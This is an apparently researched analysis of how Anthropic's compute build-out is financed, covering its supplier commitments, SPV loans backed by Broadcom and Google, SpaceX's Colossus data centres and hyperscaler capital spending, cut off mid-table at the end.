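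Revenue growth also lets Anthropic sell shares at a higher price. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Wealth Professional, *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*). Its IPO in November valued it at $1.5 trillion and was set to raise about $79.4 billion, with another $26 billion from seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Both valuations were a little over 20 times annualised revenue, and at that ratio each extra $1 billion of annualised revenue adds more than $20 billion to the company's value.

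Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic nearly covers the cost of its operations, so it can keep most of the money it raises in reserve for its long-term contracts. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The share sales in November would bring that to about $252 billion.

Suppliers then pay to build the capacity. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The suppliers can borrow against the rent Anthropic has promised. When the new capacity opens, Anthropic can serve more customers and train larger models. If revenue grows as a result, it can sign more contracts.

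*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, who discusses how the two companies earn more from each unit of compute than other buyers do and can therefore outbid them for new capacity. For Anthropic, the argument depends on revenue continuing to grow faster than the cost of compute, which it did not do in the third quarter.

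### The main supply contracts

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver it. The amounts for Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda in this table come from an October draft of the filing, as summarised in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026).

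| Supplier | Amount | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | Cloud capacity, including TPUs |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Nvidia chips in its own data centres |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Cloud capacity, including Trainium |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Cloud capacity |
| Broadcom | more than $160 billion | TPUs |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | Capacity from two neoclouds |

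Epoch AI also names CoreWeave among the companies from which Anthropic rents.

Amazon has agreed to provide up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. At OpenAI's average price in 2025, the $110 billion minimum would pay for 5 gigawatts for only about 19 months, so it probably covers just part of the agreed capacity. Futurum Group put the agreement with Google and Broadcom at 5 gigawatts, while InterCapital put it at 3.5 gigawatts for 2027 to 2031.

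Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also competitors of Anthropic, investors in it and customers for its models. Anthropic warned in the filing that they could put their own need for compute first. Having several suppliers reduces that risk. Anthropic has written software that assigns each job to whichever chips suit it, whether Trainium, TPUs or GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

Anthropic is also moving towards capacity of its own through its Anthropic Direct programme. Partners find the sites, secure the power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity directly from them. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic expects this capacity to replace its expensive short-term contracts as it comes into service. Some of the power contracts run for 20 years, so Anthropic will need new chips several times to keep using the electricity.

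### New Carlisle

Amazon built its largest data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, in northern Indiana. The campus has the computing power of 818,000 H100s, which corresponds to roughly 1.2 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, each about two-thirds as fast.

At Epoch AI's price of $4,000 per chip, those chips would cost about $5 billion, while Nvidia GB200s using the same power would cost about $22 billion. If everything else cost the same, New Carlisle would cost about $22 billion in total, rather than the $39 billion implied by Epoch AI's standard cost per gigawatt. This estimate is rough because the other parts of a Trainium server may cost more or less than those of an Nvidia server.

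The saving looks much smaller per unit of computing power. New Carlisle would cost about $27,000 per H100e, against $31,000 at OpenAI's campus in Abilene. Each Trainium2 is cheap, but the same work takes more chips, which need more building space and electricity.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic depended heavily on Amazon for computing power. The Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle and a second Amazon campus were equivalent to roughly 660,000 H100s, more than half of Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic's compute.

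### When the payments fall due

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) contrasted Anthropic's spending discipline with OpenAI's heavy spending on compute. By November 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend more than the $730 billion in OpenAI's signed contracts. Anthropic put its commitments at $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, mostly for compute and infrastructure.

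EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gave the schedule, from which the yearly averages follow:

| Period | Due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Payments are highest between late 2027 and 2030, when they average 1.7 times Anthropic's present annualised revenue. In the first year, Anthropic will probably spend more on compute than the $70.7 billion due. If its spending kept growing 4× a year, it would spend about $95 billion that year and have to buy about a quarter of its compute under new contracts.

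### The risk of buying too little or too much

A developer has to order capacity years before it knows what demand will be, and errors in its growth forecast compound. If demand grows 4× a year, the developer needs 16 times as much compute after two years, compared with four times as much if demand grows 2× a year. A developer that prepares for the faster rate and gets the slower one will have four times the capacity it needs.

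Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that a company loses customers to competitors if it buys too little compute and may be unable to pay for it if it buys too much. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten.

Anthropic bought too little compute for 2026. Its revenue in the first nine months was 13 times that of the same period a year earlier, and it had to limit customers' use and rent expensive capacity at short notice. These problems were modest compared with the risk of owing tens of billions of dollars for idle chips.

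The commitments have since become so large that Anthropic needs revenue to keep growing. This table compares the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 with what Anthropic would earn over the same twelve months at different rates of growth:

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue over the twelve months | Payments due as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68 billion | 104% |
| 10% | $87 billion | 82% |
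| 25% | $122 billion | 58% |
| 47% | $194 billion | 37% |

If revenue growth fell to about 25 per cent a quarter, roughly half its recent pace, these payments would still take about the same share of revenue as compute did in the third quarter. With no growth, the payments alone would exceed revenue. Anthropic's reserves could cover the shortfall for a while, but its share price would probably fall, making it harder to raise more money just as the larger payments began. Construction delays would postpone some of the payments, because Anthropic pays for much of the capacity only on delivery.

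Customers have made far smaller commitments to Anthropic, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than a sixth of what it must pay suppliers in the year to September 2027. It now offers businesses cheaper tokens if they agree to a minimum spend over several years.

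## Loans for Anthropic's leased chips and data centres

Suppliers build most of Anthropic's capacity with borrowed money, which Anthropic's rent is meant to repay. One set of loans, totalling $34.5 billion, finances Google TPUs for Anthropic to lease. A linked set of about $15.2 billion finances five data centres leased through the neocloud Fluidstack. Quartz (2026) reported that the chips would go to Fluidstack's sites.

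The loans total almost exactly $50 billion, the amount Anthropic said in November 2025 it would invest in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the build-out to test whether a lack of finance will soon slow the growth of compute, and concludes that it probably won't.

### How five years of rent became $34.5 billion

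Anthropic has agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years. The lessor is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for this one transaction, which borrows from investors to buy the racks of chips. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo, owns the SPV. Atlas put in $800 million, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Lenders therefore supplied about 98 per cent of the money. Anthropic has to pay the rent but owes the lenders nothing directly.

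The amount of the rent isn't public. The largest loan that a fixed yearly rent can repay in full over n years at interest rate r is:

loan = rent × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ r

The debt costs about 6 per cent a year overall, assuming US Treasury yields of around 4 per cent. Over five years at that rate, each dollar of yearly rent can repay a loan of $4.21, so repaying $34.5 billion would take about $8.2 billion a year in rent. That is nine-tenths of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but an eighth of its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. The actual rent may be lower, because the lenders also count on the chips having some value when the lease ends.

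The debt has three parts, called tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

A backstop is a promise by a stronger company to cover part of the lenders' loss if the tenant stops paying. Broadcom, which sells the chips, has a longer record of steady cash flow than Anthropic. 董 reported that Broadcom's backstop helped the A1 and A2 debt get a mid-level investment-grade rating. Banks bought A1, and A2 went to insurers and similar investors, including Athene, Apollo's own insurance company.

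The lenders pay out the $34.5 billion as the racks arrive, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, averaging about $2.2 billion each. Epoch AI expected them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Paying in stages limits the lenders' risk by keeping the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.

### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

In a quarterly report filed in June 2026, Broadcom said its backstop covers Anthropic's lease payments over five years. Broadcom's exposure rises as racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays, with a maximum of $29 billion. The maximum is $1 billion less than the A1 and A2 debt, probably because Anthropic will have repaid some of that debt before the last racks arrive.

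After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It might prefer to take over the lease if it could find another user for the chips. In a sale, the proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom pays whatever they are still owed, up to its limit. The B lenders receive money only if the sale brings in more than the A1 and A2 lenders are owed.

Suppose Anthropic defaults when the SPV still owes $20 billion on A1 and A2 and the full $4.5 billion on B. The outcome then depends on the resale value of the racks:

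| Racks sell for | A1 and A2 receive from the sale | Broadcom pays | B lenders receive | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | $8 billion | $12 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $16 billion | $16 billion | $4 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $22 billion | $20 billion | $0 | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $25 billion | $20 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion | $0 |

The A1 and A2 lenders are repaid in full in every case. If the racks resell for between $8 billion and $16 billion, a higher price within that range helps only Broadcom. The B lenders are repaid in full only if the racks sell for at least $24.5 billion, or about 70 per cent of the roughly $35 billion that the SPV raised to buy them. Used chips lose value quickly, so the B lenders depend mainly on Anthropic continuing to pay.

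A default could also depress the resale price. Anthropic would be most likely to fail if demand for AI had fallen, when other developers would have spare chips too. TPUs may be harder to sell than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies have software written for them.

### What Broadcom's backstop is worth

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion of fully drawn debt, that difference is worth $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's backstop, because the A2 lenders have both the backstop and the right to be repaid first.

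Even without Broadcom's backstop, A2 lenders would accept a lower rate than B lenders, because B lenders would absorb losses first. If A2 lenders had asked for 7.25 per cent without it, the backstop would account for 1.5 points of the gap, or $360 million a year, and being repaid first would account for the other 1.25 points. Nobody sold an A2 tranche without the backstop, so the actual split is unknown.

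The bound may not hold, because the SPV might have had to offer more than 8.5 per cent to raise the whole $34.5 billion without Broadcom. Unprotected lenders accepted that rate for only $4.5 billion. Insurers want highly rated debt to match their long-term obligations, and many might have refused an unrated loan to Anthropic's lessor at any reasonable rate.

The backstop probably matters more for the amount of money available than for the interest rate. If all the debt had cost 8.5 per cent, rent of $8.2 billion a year would still have supported a loan of $32.3 billion, only 6 per cent less.

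Broadcom takes on this risk to sell more chips. The Next Web (2026) described the arrangement as a chipmaker underwriting demand for its own product.

### Five data centres leased through Fluidstack

The second set of loans pays for buildings and their power equipment. At each site, a developer contributes land, a power connection and permits. A project company set up for the site borrows the construction money, owns the building and leases it to Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Epoch AI lists these five projects. The last column is calculated from its figures:

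| Project | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
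| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

Epoch AI's standard cost for the building, land and substations is $12 million per megawatt. At that rate, the loans for the first three sites would cover about two-thirds of the cost. The loans for River Bend and Meridian Arc exceed the standard cost, so those sites are probably more expensive than average, or their loans also cover items such as interest during construction.

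At the standard cost of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, the $35.3 billion of debt and equity in the chip financing would equip nearly 1.4 gigawatts, close to the five sites' total.

Spreading the work over five sites lets Fluidstack build them in parallel. These developers already had large power connections, which are scarce and take years to obtain.

TeraWulf, which started as a bitcoin miner, is building the Lake Mariner data centre in New York State and has promised to fund its completion. Its project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 per cent, so the interest comes to about $250 million a year. Fluidstack has leased the buildings for ten years, with two options to extend by five years each, and starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and running the equipment.

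Google backs Fluidstack's lease. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. It also gains from every TPU that the sites have room for.

Google's promise takes effect only when the lease on a building begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the work. That helps explain why they charge 2 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, although a large technology company backs each loan. Epoch AI also points to the conditions and limits on Google's support. It can't measure how that support affects the interest rate, because all of the Lake Mariner debt has it.

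The two sets of loans share some risks. If a building is late, the racks can't be installed on time, which would probably delay the release of money from the chip loan. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would struggle to pay its own rent, and Google and Broadcom might both have to pay at the same time. Anthropic's chip lease ends halfway through the ten-year building lease at Lake Mariner, so the building will need new chips, or a new agreement for the old ones, to keep earning its rent.

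The first racks were due in mid-2026, and Epoch AI reported in August that deployment had begun. Judging by the schedule for releasing the money, most of the capacity was still to come.

### Larger loans in autumn 2026

Apollo (2026) called the $34.5 billion loan the largest private financing ever. The loan was the first from the AI XPV Platform, a programme that Broadcom (2026) announced with Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone. The platform is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of Broadcom's chips through 2028 for several developers, including OpenAI.

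A larger deal followed on 26 October, when Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion for more Broadcom chips and networking equipment. A new SPV will buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic. About $43.5 billion of the financing is first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the equipment, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report. The rest is second-lien debt, which ranks behind the first-lien debt in the same way as the B tranche. Broadcom supports an amount equal to the first-lien debt.

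| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt with Broadcom's support | $30 billion | about $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt without it | $4.5 billion | about $19.5 billion |
| Share without support | 13% | 31% |
| Deliveries begin | Mid-2026 | 2027 |

The unprotected part grew more than fourfold in less than five months. This is the best evidence that lenders are becoming more willing to rely on Anthropic itself, but it comes mostly from one firm, Blackstone, the only lender to have committed to the second-lien debt. The banks and Blackstone didn't announce the interest rates, so the price of the extra risk is unknown.

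Broadcom is also lending Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease Broadcom's chips, according to Anthropic's IPO filing. Under a backstop, Broadcom pays only after a default, but here it provides cash from the start. The loan would make Anthropic Broadcom's largest customer, with about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027, according to trend's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026). Anthropic warned in the filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to Dina's *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (2026).

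Nvidia supports its customers in similar ways. In October it was reportedly negotiating a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI, according to trend, more than twice the $105 billion it had offered for the Pike County campus in August.

### Whether finance will limit the growth of compute

Epoch AI argues that investors lent nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when it was still a small company, and that much of the money was in place before revenue surged. However, Broadcom and Apollo arranged the chip loan, about 70 per cent of the total, on 8 June, when Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion and the company had just raised $65 billion from investors. Epoch AI's point about timing therefore seems to apply mainly to the data-centre loans, which Google backed.

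Investors took little risk on Anthropic alone. Apart from the $800 million of equity, only the $4.5 billion B tranche, 9 per cent of the debt, had no support from a supplier. The loans are evidence that a fast-growing developer can borrow on the strength of Google's and Broadcom's credit, but not that Anthropic could have raised the same sum by itself when its revenue was $9 billion a year.

Epoch AI's conclusion still looks right for the near term. Anthropic's suppliers raised another $63 billion within months, and more of it was unprotected. They may have hoped to raise more. In August, Broadcom was seeking up to $100 billion for Anthropic and other companies, including about $30 billion of junior debt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing*. The October deal was more than a third smaller, but it was only for Anthropic, so the other companies'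 loans may come later.

In the longer term, the limit may be how much risk the suppliers can carry. Broadcom's two backstops could cost it up to $72.5 billion, more than the $66.7 billion it owed on its borrowings in May 2026. At the time, it had $19.6 billion in cash, and its business was bringing in $10.5 billion a quarter. If the $42 billion loan is separate from the leases that the backstops cover, it would bring Broadcom's total exposure to Anthropic to nearly $115 billion. The two backstops may not reach their maximums at the same time, since the first will shrink as Anthropic pays rent. But if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would also lose its largest customer just as it had to pay the lenders.

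KSL reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom made several such deals in a short period.

At $26 billion per gigawatt, the chips and networking for the platform's full 20 gigawatts would cost about $520 billion. If Broadcom backed 69 per cent of that, the same share as in October, it would guarantee about $360 billion in total, more than eight years of operating cash flow at the rate of early 2026. Repayments would keep the amount outstanding below that total, and Broadcom's cash flow is growing. Even so, lenders will probably have to accept a larger unprotected share, or other companies will have to provide backstops.

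*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article published by The Information, presents money as already the main obstacle, partly because lenders worry that chips age quickly and that a few customers account for most of the demand. The neocloud executives quoted in it make weaker claims. Charles Fisher of Lambda thought both worries were mistaken and said that coordination can be a bigger problem than capital, because data centres take years to build and demand appears much faster. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that investors will always finance contracts with customers that have investment-grade credit ratings. Nebius can rely on Meta's creditworthiness, much as Anthropic's lessor relies on Broadcom's, because Meta has agreed to buy any capacity that Nebius doesn't sell to others.

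## SpaceX: the Colossus data centres, built for its own models and rented to rivals

SpaceX, one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, also competes with it. xAI, the AI developer Elon Musk founded in 2023, built two very large data centres in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, to train and run its Grok models. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026. By early June it had agreed to rent much of the data centres' capacity to Anthropic and Google.

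### Construction in stages

xAI saved time on Colossus 1 by using the shell of an existing factory. The construction times and chip counts in this table come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, and the site totals from Epoch AI:

| Date | Site | Stage | Site total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100s, 130 MW, in 122 days | 100,000 |
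| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | Later additions | 280,000 |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200s, 210 MW, in 91 days | 280,000 |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB300s, 220 MW, in 64 days | 560,000 |
| July 2026 (forecast) | Colossus 2 | At least 220,000 GB300s, over 400 MW | 1,100,000 |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW in total | 1,475,000 |

SpaceX compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land. The 91 days it gives for Colossus 2 probably exclude some of the preparation, because Epoch AI's timeline for the site starts in February 2025 and shows no chips running until October. Even those eight months are only a third of the benchmark time, for a data centre with twice the power.

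SpaceX also told investors in June that xAI was the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The two finished stages at Colossus 2 came to only 430 megawatts, and Colossus 1 had a little over 300. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts on 6 November, behind Amazon's New Carlisle. Later that month Epoch AI raised the figure to 1,246 megawatts, which put Colossus 2 ahead. The extra 300 megawatts could power about 150,000 Blackwells, though part of the increase may reflect a revised estimate rather than new capacity. About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2's lead is uncertain. Epoch AI projects 1,531 megawatts at the site in 2027.

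### Gas turbines and batteries

A large grid connection can take years, because the utility may first have to build new lines and substations. SpaceX first powers its data centres with gas turbines at or near the site and connects them to the grid over time. It also installs large batteries, including what it calls the first gigawatt-scale installation of Tesla's Megapacks. Thousands of chips in a training run start and pause together, so the site's demand can change sharply within a second. Turbines respond too slowly to match these changes, but batteries can supply or absorb the difference.

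Power from small turbines usually costs more than grid power, but the rent earned by opening early far exceeds the difference. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a 220-megawatt cluster would use about $11 million of grid electricity a month. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, the number in one such cluster. If on-site power cost three times as much as grid power, the extra $22 million a month would be about 2 per cent of that rent. By waiting a year for grid power, SpaceX would lose $11 billion in rent.

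SpaceX says Colossus 2 cost "considerably" less per megawatt to build than industry benchmarks. An earlier version of the prospectus gave the cost as $2.7 million per megawatt, but SpaceX removed the figure, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. Epoch AI's standard figure is $12 million, more than four times as much. SpaceX's figure apparently excludes chips and may also exclude some power equipment. If it is right, the buildings for 1,246 megawatts cost about $3.4 billion instead of $15 billion. Servers and networking would cost another $32 billion at standard prices, so SpaceX would have saved about a quarter on the whole site.

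### The lawsuit over the Southaven turbines

The turbines for Colossus 2 stand in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the company unlawfully installed and ran dozens of gas turbines there (Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*). The alleged emissions exceed 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer (Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*).

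xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue, that the turbines were "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, and that the law allowing citizens to bring such suits was unconstitutional. The US Justice Department took xAI's side in June 2026. It asked to join the case and end it, arguing that the NAACP could not sue over the government's objection, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*.

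In October, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI but denied it the power to end the suit, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reported. On 30 October she rejected xAI's three arguments for dismissal and held that the turbines are not mobile sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The NAACP wants the court to stop xAI from operating the Southaven plant, so if xAI loses, part of Colossus 2 could be without power until the grid or permitted generators can replace the plant.

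### Who paid for the chips

xAI's revenue came nowhere near its spending. The figures for SpaceX's AI division include X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025:

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter, 2026 | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter, 2026 | $2.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $15.8 billion |

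The first two rows come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and the last from ICT Business.

SpaceX paid for xAI entirely in shares, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, so the merger raised no cash. But it gave the AI business access to the profits of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX's connectivity division, which is mostly Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, about a third of what the AI division invested that year. A month after the merger, SpaceX also took out a bridge loan, a short-term loan to cover it until permanent funding arrives, and in May it enlarged its credit line.

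SpaceX leases some of the computing equipment from Valor, a firm run by SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, and owes about $20.2 billion under the lease, according to SpaceWar. Valor can borrow against the rent, as the lessor can in Anthropic's TPU lease. Because Gracias has an interest on both sides, outside shareholders have reason to ask whether the rent is fair.

The largest sum came from the stock market, where SpaceX offered 555.6 million shares in June 2026 at an expected $135 each, which would raise $75 billion. Capital expenditure for the whole company reached $19.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). At that rate, $75 billion would last a little under a year. Analysts expect SpaceX to invest about $70 billion in 2026 and $197 billion in 2028, and they expect its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

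According to S&P Global (2026), SpaceX's managers have an even larger target of up to 20 gigawatts of AI power and cooling by the end of 2027, though about 15 gigawatts is more realistic. Servers and networking for 15 gigawatts of IT power would cost about $390 billion at Epoch AI's standard price. Even if SpaceX invested as much in 2027 as analysts expect for 2028, its total investment for 2026 and 2027 would be only $267 billion. Much of the capacity would therefore have no chips at first, or would hold chips owned by someone else.

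### The contracts with Anthropic and Google

In early May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at a rate of 80× a year in the first quarter, when the company had planned for 10× (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)). Two weeks later Anthropic announced it would also use GB200s at Colossus 2, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Under the contracts, Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for about 325,000 GPUs at the two sites until May 2029.

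In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing capacity from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Verdict put the capacity at about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs.

The two contracts have a combined face value of about $75 billion, but much of that isn't guaranteed. After the first three months, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can take the chips back for its own models and Anthropic can leave for cheaper capacity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements SpaceX signed that quarter, probably because the $75 billion figure includes payments that customers can still avoid.

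In its own IPO filing, Anthropic later put its SpaceX contracts at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, compared with about $45 billion agreed in May, which implies that it has since arranged to rent much more. Revenue at SpaceX's AI division nearly tripled to $7.56 billion in the third quarter. A full quarter of Anthropic's rent at the May price accounts for $3.75 billion of that. The rest came from sources such as X, Grok, other compute customers and Cursor, a coding-tool company that SpaceX has acquired.

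### The price per H100e-hour

The monthly fees and GPU counts give a rough price for computing power. This calculation assumes a 730-hour month and counts each Blackwell as 2.5 H100e. For Anthropic, it uses the May terms and Epoch AI's figure of 280,000 H100e for Colossus 1, and treats the other 105,000 GPUs as GB200s. For Google, it assumes the 110,000 GPUs are Blackwells, because one Colossus 2 cluster has that many.

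| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $0.92 billion |
| GPUs | 325,000 | 110,000 |
| Computing power | 543,000 H100e | 275,000 H100e |
| Price per H100e-hour | $3.16 | $4.58 |

The mix of chips is the main uncertainty. Anthropic's price would be $5.27 if every GPU were an H100 and $2.11 if all were Blackwells. Google's would be lower if SpaceX supplied Rubins, Nvidia's next generation. The fees cover access to the chips, however much the customer uses them, as well as electricity, storage and networking.

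OpenAI paid about $2 per H100e-hour in 2025, and rental prices had risen about 30 per cent by May 2026, to roughly $2.60. Anthropic therefore seems to have paid about a fifth more than the $2.60 rate, and Google about three-quarters more. Part of Google's premium may reflect the GB300's larger memory, which the H100e measure doesn't include.

### Demand for Grok

In spring 2026 the two Colossus sites had about 840,000 H100 equivalents in operation, and Anthropic's contracts covered nearly two-thirds of that amount. SpaceX said it still had enough compute for its own training and inference. If so, Grok needed far less than xAI had built. The analysis Morningstar published likewise described the deal as making money from "dormant capacity".

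Revenue also suggests weak demand. Cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the AI division's $2.56 billion in the second quarter, leaving just under $1 billion from Grok, X and everything else. That was about 30 per cent more than the division's revenue a year earlier, which Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* put at $737 million. Anthropic's revenue, by comparison, grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter. Grok's use is growing faster than the division's non-cloud revenue. Its features had 117 million monthly users in March 2026, up from 89 million in December, but many of them may pay nothing.

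SpaceX is still developing its own models. It was training Grok-5 at Colossus 2 when it signed the contract with Anthropic, and the site's computing power has more than doubled since April. It also got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, partly for data from programmers' work and partly for steady demand for inference. Cursor was Anthropic's largest customer in 2025, so SpaceX may be able to move some of that work to Grok.

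### What working capacity is worth

At $3.16 an hour, one H100e earns about $27,700 a year. Each one at OpenAI's Abilene campus cost about $31,000 in total, including the chip and the building. If SpaceX's costs were similar, Anthropic's rent would cover them in a little over a year, before running costs such as electricity. The Morningstar analysis gives a payback of only 2.2 months, even at double the disclosed construction cost, but it apparently leaves out the chips, which are most of the expense.

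Some of the H100s at Colossus 1 had been running for about 20 months when Anthropic rented them. That counts against the fear that AI chips become nearly worthless within a couple of years, although the single monthly fee covers both old and new chips, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic paid for the old ones.

The price Anthropic pays is a poor guide to what lenders would recover after a default. Anthropic was short of compute, and the chips it rented already had power, cooling and a building, so it could start using them within weeks. A lender selling a failed developer's racks in a weak market might have no powered site to offer with them and no buyer in such a hurry. SpaceX is also exposed to a weak market, because Anthropic can leave at 90 days' notice. If the price fell back to $2 per H100e-hour, the capacity Anthropic rented in May would earn about $9.5 billion a year instead of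 $15 billion.

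## Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta: cash flow, bonds and joint ventures

SpaceX needed a stock-market listing to pay for its data centres. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta already had very profitable businesses, and for years the cash from those businesses covered the whole cost of building their data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, only Microsoft's business still brought in enough cash to do this.

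The four companies spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in that quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, who compiles the figures from their results:

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
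| Google | $51.4 billion | 114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | 30% | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
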